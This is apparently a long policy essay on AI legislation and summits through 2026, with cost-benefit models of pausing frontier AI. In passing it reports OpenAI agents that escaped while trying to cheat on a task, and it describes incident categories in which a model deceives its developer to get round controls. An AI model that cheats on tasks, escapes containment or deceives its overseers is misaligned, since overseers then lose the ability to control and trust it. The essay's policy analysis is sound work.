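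The theory suggests that the two aims compete most at the last stage, when leaders choose which bills get a vote. It also suggests that a crisis can help both, because leaders who have made time for AI can consider several AI bills together. But once Congress has passed an AI bill, it will probably move on. Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) makes this point about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, warning that the bill could end the chance for stronger rules. On this view, a weak law on superintelligence risk may be a bigger threat to a strong one than any law on chatbots.

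The last stage was the bottleneck in 2026. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its three prominent proposals, which included the ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

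Drafting bills was much easier. In June, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to protect children from chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026), and in December he introduced one on frontier AI. On the same Wednesday in October, one Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and another published a plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

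None of this proves that the aims crowded each other out. Leaders often leave a bill waiting because they dislike it or don't have the votes, and they quickly find time for bills they want. If every AI bill is stalled, dropping one may not help the others advance.

### One broad bill or several narrow ones

Combining bills saves floor time, but it can lose votes. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 60 want rules for chatbots, 60 want audits of frontier models, and 35 want both. Each bill would pass on its own if it came to a vote. If members accept a combined bill whenever it contains something they want, it gets 60 + 60 − 35 = 85 votes. If they reject it whenever it contains something they don't want, it gets 35 votes and both aims fail.

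The reception of the Great American AI Act was closer to the second case. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It combined audits of the leading AI companies with sections on workers, cybersecurity and research, and it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A supporter quoted in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward* praised it for protecting workers and making frontier systems accountable.

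But the freeze angered people with different concerns. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

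Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The escape of the OpenAI agents had just come to light, and one co-sponsor called the situation "a four-alarm fire" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This is the kind of crisis Jones and Baumgartner describe. It helped work on superintelligence risk more than the other aims, since the sponsors left out the workforce and research sections. They also left out the whistleblower protections, which a Canary Institute post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the best-designed part of the original draft. Those protections would have covered the whole industry, so they could have helped an employee who saw a chatbot harming children as well as one who saw a model deceiving its developers.

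### California passed both

In autumn 2025 California enacted laws on frontier AI and companion chatbots within two weeks of each other. SB 53, the frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious safety incidents to the state and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. The law mainly aims to reduce catastrophic risk, including loss of control, but it also starts planning for a public computing cluster that could support useful research.

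SB 243, signed on 13 October, deals with a present harm. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

The two bills had different authors and neither depended on the other. California's legislature can also handle many more bills than Congress. Newsom signed nearly 800 bills that year, almost six times the yearly average for the Congress that ended in January 2025, so one more AI bill added little to the legislature's workload.

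California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. He said he vetoed it because it might in practice ban children from using such products altogether, an objection that would have applied whether or not SB 53 existed. California is only one state, but it shows that a legislature can serve both aims in the same session if it has time for both and neither bill is too ambitious for the governor.

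### The vote against a moratorium

The clearest alliance between supporters of the two aims formed in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to use a tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Child-safety groups opposed the moratorium because states were writing chatbot laws, unions because states were limiting the use of AI to manage workers, and AI-risk groups because states were the only governments in the country likely to regulate frontier developers soon. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

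Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to drop it once he had clearly lost. He had earlier negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted child-safety laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal after child-safety advocates complained that this condition made the exemption unreliable. A more reliable exemption might have won over the advocates and left the AI-risk groups with fewer allies.

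Blocking a law also takes much less time and agreement than passing one. The allies didn't have to choose between chatbots and frontier models, because one amendment left states free to regulate both. But a single federal law can override the work of many state legislatures. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden parts of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It exempted laws that protect minors, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, warned that loose drafting could also affect state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. A federal law about superintelligence risk could then weaken people's protection from bad medical chatbots, even if Congress never intended it to.

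### What the summits dropped

International summits have even less time than legislatures because they last a few days, and the host largely sets the agenda. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, though they also mentioned bias and privacy. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Governments agreed that by the following summit, in France, they would propose thresholds for how much danger would be unacceptable without safeguards.

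The thresholds were never set. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused it on investment, public-interest projects and the environment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, took "People, Planet and Progress" as its themes and devoted one of its seven working groups to safe and trusted AI.

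Here one agenda did displace the other, at least at the summits themselves. The summits lost, among other things, a deadline at which heads of government could have compared the companies' promises with what they had done. Poorer countries and uses of AI in farming, health and education gained a bigger part in the discussion. But the hosts didn't have to give up the thresholds to get this, because one of the meeting's seven working groups could have taken on the job that governments had set in Seoul.

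The change also had causes other than adoption. President Trump, who favored light regulation, had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, so American support for thresholds would have been unlikely whatever else was on the agenda. Some safety work also continued elsewhere, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

### Washington up to December 2026

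Presidents can start some AI programmes without waiting for Congress. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Researchers would use them to train scientific models and build agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The programme serves near-term applications in fields such as energy and materials, and starting it took no floor time in Congress. But Congress still has to fund it each year, and any president can end it.

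The White House also acted on frontier AI. An order in June 2026 covered early access to advanced models, which can help address hacking and other misuse today as well as loss of control. An accord with the industry followed on 29 September. It could reduce present harms or superintelligence risk if companies keep to it, but it is not a statute. In December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter *Transformer* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

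The same issue compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from the summer's drafts.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

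The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Developers would have to meet government standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. But most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

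| Measure | Near-term applications | Present harms | Superintelligence risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A little, through public computing | A little | Main aim |
| SB 243 (California) | No | Main aim | No |
| Genesis Mission | Main aim | No | No |
| June 2026 order | No | Some misuse | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | A little | Main aim |
| MONITOR Act | No | Some misuse | Main aim |
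| SAFE AI Act | No | Some, through liability | Main aim |

Few of the measures do much for more than one aim. Most hospitals and laboratories can use AI without a new federal law, whereas nobody can force a company to submit to testing without one, so the table is weak evidence that applications are losing in Congress. Supporters of applications also have powerful allies in the executive branch. They would lose more if Congress cut the Genesis Mission in the annual budget than if it spent a week debating audits.

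### A crowded start to 2027

The Congress that received these proposals ends on 3 January. Any bills it hasn't passed will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act will pass within a few months. With the 56 Senate seats that Democrats seemed likely to win when he wrote, they would need only four Republicans to end debate. The president would still have to sign the bill. Hashim hopes that defeat will make Trump more willing to do so, but this is a guess.

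Other AI subjects may compete with both aims for lawmakers' time in early 2027. Members of both parties spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips that may have reached China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. Local voters were also angry about data centres, and went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026). A committee that spends the spring on smuggled chips and electricity bills will have less time for both chatbots and superintelligence.

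### Do shared measures serve both aims?

Lawmakers can save time by passing measures that serve both aims. Testing, incident reporting and liability rules are the usual candidates, but how far each serves both depends on its details.

Testing needs skilled staff, secure computers and access to models, and one agency could use all of these for several purposes. But the tests would differ in content and timing. Checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen reveals little about whether it will encourage a suicidal teenager during a month of conversations. A test before public release protects customers, but an AI agent can escape while a company is still using it internally, so people worried about loss of control need earlier tests. A law that paid for one agency but specified only one kind of test would mostly serve one aim.

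Incident reporting has the same problem. The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a model deceives its developer to get round controls, or the developer loses control of it. These would be valuable warnings about superintelligence risk. But the bill's emergency powers depended on catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If a chatbot contributed to 50 suicides in 50 separate conversations, a company could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. Adding a category for serious harm to individual users would make the system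 useful to many more people, but it would also mean many more reports to read.

Liability works better for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes. A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI agents do has a reason to control them, whether the victim is a hacked business or a patient. But the SAFE AI Act's liability rule concerns third parties, so it might not help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot, since the teenager is a customer. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed what the company can pay, as when a company worth $100 billion owes $1 trillion, and after extinction no one would be left to sue or be sued. The threat of a lawsuit can push companies to prevent smaller accidents with the same causes, but it can't replace rules that apply before the harm occurs.

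Supporters say such measures also help applications. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, told the Office of Rep. Lieu that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", in support of a bill requiring large developers to be able to shut down their systems. He expects good controls to help companies sell to cautious customers. That is plausible for hospitals, which won't buy an agent they can't stop, but Beall was promoting the bill and offered no figures. The small number of companies covered is a better reason to think frontier rules won't burden most applications. The July FRONTIER Act would have required ongoing outside assessment of only about five developers, and a start-up making software to read X-rays would have had no obligations under it.

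### Where alliances break

The groups that opposed the moratorium have kept working together. In September 2026 ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders calling for binding safety standards, independent testing and respect for state laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, and Consumer Reports signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute. The letter's minimum demands mostly concern frontier AI, and extra rules for children's chatbots appear only among other measures the signers say deserve attention. Child-safety groups still had a reason to sign, because many of the laws they care about are state laws, which the signers want Congress to leave alone.

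The alliance is weaker on open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building, and academics can study it without a company's permission. But a developer can't recall an open model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Open models were one source of the 2024 dispute in California over SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut down large models and held them responsible for severe harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who works on AI for healthcare, argued that it would damage open research. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings. SB 53 passed a year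 later without the shutdown requirement. An approval system such as MONITOR's could revive the dispute over open models, because a regulator might reasonably approve a model for use through a company's website but refuse to let the company publish its weights.

Money is another source of strain. Gage describes an "AI Safety" faction whose main campaign network received $40 million from Anthropic, and an "AI Populist" faction that thinks the problem is who controls the technology. Both spent money in the midterms on what a widely used tracker classifies as the pro-safety side. But one populist group says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", presumably including Anthropic's.

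The hardest disagreement may be about slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response. Monitoring is easy to support because it does patients no harm. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities is harder to support, because someone who hopes the next general model will help cure a disease could favor every test in the bill and still oppose a limit. Sponsors could keep that person's support for testing and reporting by moving the limits to a separate bill. They would then need floor time for both bills, and Congress might decide after passing the first that it had done enough about AI.

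## Would slowing frontier AI give up near-term benefits?

The aims of gaining near-term benefits from AI and reducing superintelligence risk conflict most directly over whether to slow development. If better AI would save lives, a pause would let some people die who would otherwise have lived, but it could save many more if it also made extinction less likely.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued against delay on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). He called the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative, and he wanted safety research to proceed alongside more capable systems.

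But the tangible benefits come from existing systems, which would stay in use under a simple pause on development. The pause would give up the benefits of systems nobody has built yet. Those benefits are predictions too, so Castro can't dismiss the risks as speculative without weakening his own case.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since made a more careful argument for hurrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette.

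He starts by assuming that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it now then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. According to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the limit falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

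Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He also considers waiting, which gives safety research time to reduce the danger while people continue to die of other causes. In his basic model, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

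In Bostrom's model, if safety work cuts the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in both cases because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best wait is also short when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon done.

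However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years of remaining life. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that means 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most deaths happen in old age, so relatively few of the people alive today would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. That is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the right answer lies between eight months and 11 years.

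The advice also changes if people care less about the distant future. When each year counts 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that safety research can't reduce goes from worth taking immediately to never worth taking.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly to AGI and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the actual system, which counts against an early pause. But if OpenAI's president is right that Astra may already be AGI, the time for the pause Bostrom proposes could be close.

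Bostrom also says that a medical breakthrough, whether from less advanced AI or ordinary medicine, could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that such a breakthrough will come soon, partly because of clinical trials.

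### If future generations count

Bostrom's calculations include only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this alarming from a philosopher known for his concern about the far future. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the source of the best-known argument against delay, concludes that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people can only hasten or delay progress by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, one extra percentage point of chance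 of reaching it is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

At that rate, a two-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a five-millionth of a percentage point. The lives that AI might save during those two years hardly affect that conclusion.

The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care only about those now living would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age, and the 2026 paper does that calculation. Much of the dispute about delay is therefore a moral disagreement that better forecasts of AI progress won't settle.

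*Astronomical Waste* doesn't justify every pause, though. If a pause raised existential risk by even a tiny amount, the same arithmetic would count heavily against it. A permanent ban might also be an existential catastrophe if people could never reach the stars without superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. The argument therefore favours a long delay over a permanent ban such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

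Haggstrom also objects that nobody has asked the public. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence, and expects most people to refuse a sizeable risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. This is a strong objection to a company acting alone. But a pause also puts some people's lives at risk without their consent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from faster development, and a healthy majority could easily outvote them.

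### Growth against survival

AI could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much danger that wealth would justify. The figures below come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year, but also carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life to someone whose yearly consumption is *c*, measured in years of that consumption. For the average American today it is about 6. Running AI for another year gains *g* in consumption and costs *δ* × *v*(*c*) in expected loss of life. Society should therefore continue until consumption reaches the level *c*\* at which

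*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

Jones tries a growth rate of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, though he calls his risk figures "completely made up". The ratio *g*/*δ* is then 10, so society should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

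| Effect of doubling income on the value of an extra dollar | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Falls to an eighth | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Changing a fairly technical assumption about the value of money thus changes the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 25. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not start under any of the three assumptions.

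In a second model, Jones finds that society should accept a much higher risk of extinction from AI if AI also lengthens lives. Society chooses between growing at 2% and accepting a one-time risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. If doubling income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. That limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

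In Jones's model, most of the case for taking a large risk is that better medicine would lengthen lives. If narrow AI or today's general-purpose models could achieve that by themselves, the remaining reason to take the risk would be faster economic growth, which justifies a far smaller risk.

When Jones gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to about 3% without longer lives but rises to 91% with them, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* only because a society that refuses the gamble in Jones's model never gets the longer lives. If it could get them later at less risk, caring about future generations would again favour patience.

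Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of delay. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation shows what someone has to believe to support or oppose a pause. All three of these inputs are invented:

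- Better AI would save *b* = 5 million lives a year.
- A share *f* = 0.5 of those lives would be saved by tools that the pause still allows.
- The pause lasts *T* = 2 years.

The cost of the pause is

(1 − *f*) × *b* × *T* = 0.5 × 5 million × 2 = 5 million lives

With 8.2 billion people alive, extinction would kill 1,640 times as many. The pause therefore breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 1/1,640, or about 0.061 percentage points. The result changes with *f*:

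| Share *f* that the pause still allows | Lives lost to the pause | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 5 million | 0.061 percentage points |
| 0 | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |

The required cuts in extinction risk are small. Even if better AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year from the first day, and the pause allowed no useful tools, a two-year pause would only need to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points to break even. Counting future generations, which this calculation ignores, would make the required cut even smaller.

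The length of the pause also matters, and the Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed end. With *f* at 0.5, each year of a pause means 2.5 million lives lost, so a 33-year pause would need to cut the risk by a full percentage point to offset those losses.

People disagree about *f* mostly because they disagree about which benefits need frontier AI. Someone impressed by AlphaFold and the Swedish breast-screening trial might put *f* near 0.9. Someone who shares Dario Amodei's hope that AI will end most cancer would put *f* much lower and *b* well above 5 million.

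Slow clinical trials don't necessarily reduce the benefits lost to a pause. If a cure takes eight years to test, finding it two years later means approving it two years later, so the delay still leads to deaths, only further in the future. A pause gives up less if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, because finding more of them sooner would only lengthen the queue. It also gives up less if hospitals need the time to learn to use the AI they have, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about deployment suggests.

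### Would a pause lower the risk?

All these figures assume that a pause makes extinction less likely, which depends on what people do with the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world from the danger of building a stronger one. Gan points out that a pause stops only the danger from building. The danger from the existing model adds up every month, so a pause without useful safety research makes things worse.

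Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Gan assumes that safety research is productive enough that a one-year pause at the start would cut this risk to 40%. His figures imply that the same pause would raise the risk to almost 76% if the research achieved nothing.

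In this scenario, a pause does a lot of good if it is productive and little harm if it isn't. A lower starting risk wouldn't change that. If the risk started at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same proportional reduction would bring it to about 2%. That drop of three percentage points is about a hundred times what a one-year pause needs to break even when *f* is 0.5, if losing control means extinction. But the result depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

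Gan shows how much that number matters. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk below about 5% in any month. Safety research would then have to halve the danger of the final model almost six times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17. The regulator has 30 months, counting the 18 months of development and the year or so a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 34 months, and no plan can both keep the risk that low and stay ahead of the rival.

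Gan also estimates what users would lose. In one plan, the developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research before resuming development. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get no service at all for the first two and a half years, which a clinic that relied on an AI assistant would find hard to accept. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value under another plan that keeps to the same limit. A pause would protect near-term applications much better if it left customers their usual share of the chips and moved only the chips used for building stronger models to safety research.

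Rivals may not pause. Castro argues that China will continue whatever the United States does, so a ban would give up America's lead without removing the danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those estimates, a country that paused alone for two years would fall behind.

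*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this race and finds that competitors undervalue waiting because each fears coming second. That fear makes a pause by one country less likely to work, but it also means they may all be moving faster than they would if they could trust each other. The finding therefore supports an agreement that each side can verify much more than it supports racing.

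Suppose a pause cuts extinction risk by one percentage point if everyone joins, and raises it by one point if development moves to a less careful rival. These figures are invented too. If *q* is the chance that development moves, the expected cut is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 1 = 1 − 2*q* percentage points

With *f* at 0.5, the pause breaks even when *q* is about 47%. Changing *f* from 0.9 to 0 lowers this break-even value only from 49% to 44%. If the careless rival would raise the risk by three points instead of one, the break-even value falls to about 23%. When a pause could change the risk this much, whether rivals join matters far more than how many useful tools the pause allows.

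Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to backfire. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends. If the pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. He thinks a leading developer would avoid many of these problems by using part of its own lead to pause, but such a pause can last only until a competitor catches up.

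### What if the risk is overestimated?

David Thorstad's criticism of the argument that AI systems would seek power is directly relevant to whether to slow frontier AI. He accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money is too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

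He also tried a well-known example on GPT-4o, by then an old model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will follow instructions so literally that it does something monstrous. But a model can give the right answer and still behave badly. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 did behave badly, but they were trying to cheat on a task, not take over the world, so they don't prove the stronger claim either.

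Thorstad argues that governments should demand an argument as strong as their level of concern. Doubts about AI risk, he adds, make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health, climate change or the immediate harms of AI. The break-even calculation shows where this would affect a pause. Suppose that a two-year pause removes a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is:

| Extinction risk without a pause | Cut from the pause | Worth it if *f* = 0.9? | Worth it if *f* = 0.5? | Worth it if *f* = 0? |
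|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.05 percentage points | Yes | No | No |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | No | No | No |

At 5%, the pause is worthwhile whatever share of the benefits it allows. At 0.5%, the answer depends on *f*, so supporters of a pause would have good reason to exempt as many medical tools as possible. At 0.1%, the pause loses more lives than it saves under all three assumptions, at least if we count only people alive today.

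Thorstad doesn't estimate the risk in this paper. Gaps in the arguments for catastrophe are a good reason to lower an estimate that rested on them, but they don't show that the risk is below roughly 0.6%, the level at which the pause stops being worthwhile when *f* is 0.5. Gan cites estimates ranging from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%. Someone who rejects a pause because the risk is low therefore has to believe that most of these estimates are at least ten times too high, or that a pause would remove much less than a tenth of the danger.

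## When do useful applications lower long-term risk, and when do they raise it?

The break-even figures for a pause included the lives that useful AI would save, but not any effect of its use on the risk of extinction. Some applications must affect that risk. A program that finds security flaws in a power grid can lower it by making the grid harder for a hostile AI to seize, while a popular chatbot can raise it by helping its maker pay for a more powerful successor.

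### Getting the defence first

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive to reduce a particular risk. Governments and funders would delay dangerous technologies where they could and speed up protective ones. A protective technology might defend against a danger (as a vaccine does), make a risky technology safer, or replace it (as solar panels replace coal). Bostrom first proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) and returned to it in *Superintelligence*, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much older precedent in China's Warring States period, when the followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical.

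Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve. If each unprotected year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the two-year gap carries a risk of about 2%. Developing the defence two years sooner or delaying the dangerous technology by two years would remove that risk. Speeding up both by two years would leave the gap unchanged, and the difficulty with general-purpose AI is that it tends to speed up both.

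Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Foresight is easier for a vaccine than for a language model, whose developers can't list its uses in advance.

### What Buterin and Forethought would speed up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of the idea "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants better defences in physical safety, biology, computer security and information. He also wants them to work without giving a central authority more power, because that authority may become a danger too.

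Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. Pocket devices now detect the new virus in the air, and any modern medical facility will soon be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. Most buildings filter their air anyway, so the disease dies out once 60% of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. None of this requires superintelligence, and some of it would be pleasant to have even without a pandemic. He thinks many technologies help people both survive and thrive. Solar panels and batteries, for example, provide cheap energy and make a town less dependent on a distant power station.

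AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might be only six years away, which would be too soon for most of these defences. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. He first proposes legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks in the course of a catastrophe. This would give a water company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way to do this would be to make industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week. So even the leading advocate of d/acc doesn't think it is sufficient if superintelligence is close.

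Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) put more emphasis on decisions in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a report for the research group Forethought. They would speed up AI that helps people understand a fast-moving situation or cooperate, for example through automated negotiation between countries or laboratories. They would also speed up tools aimed at particular risks, including tools for information security and automated AI safety research.

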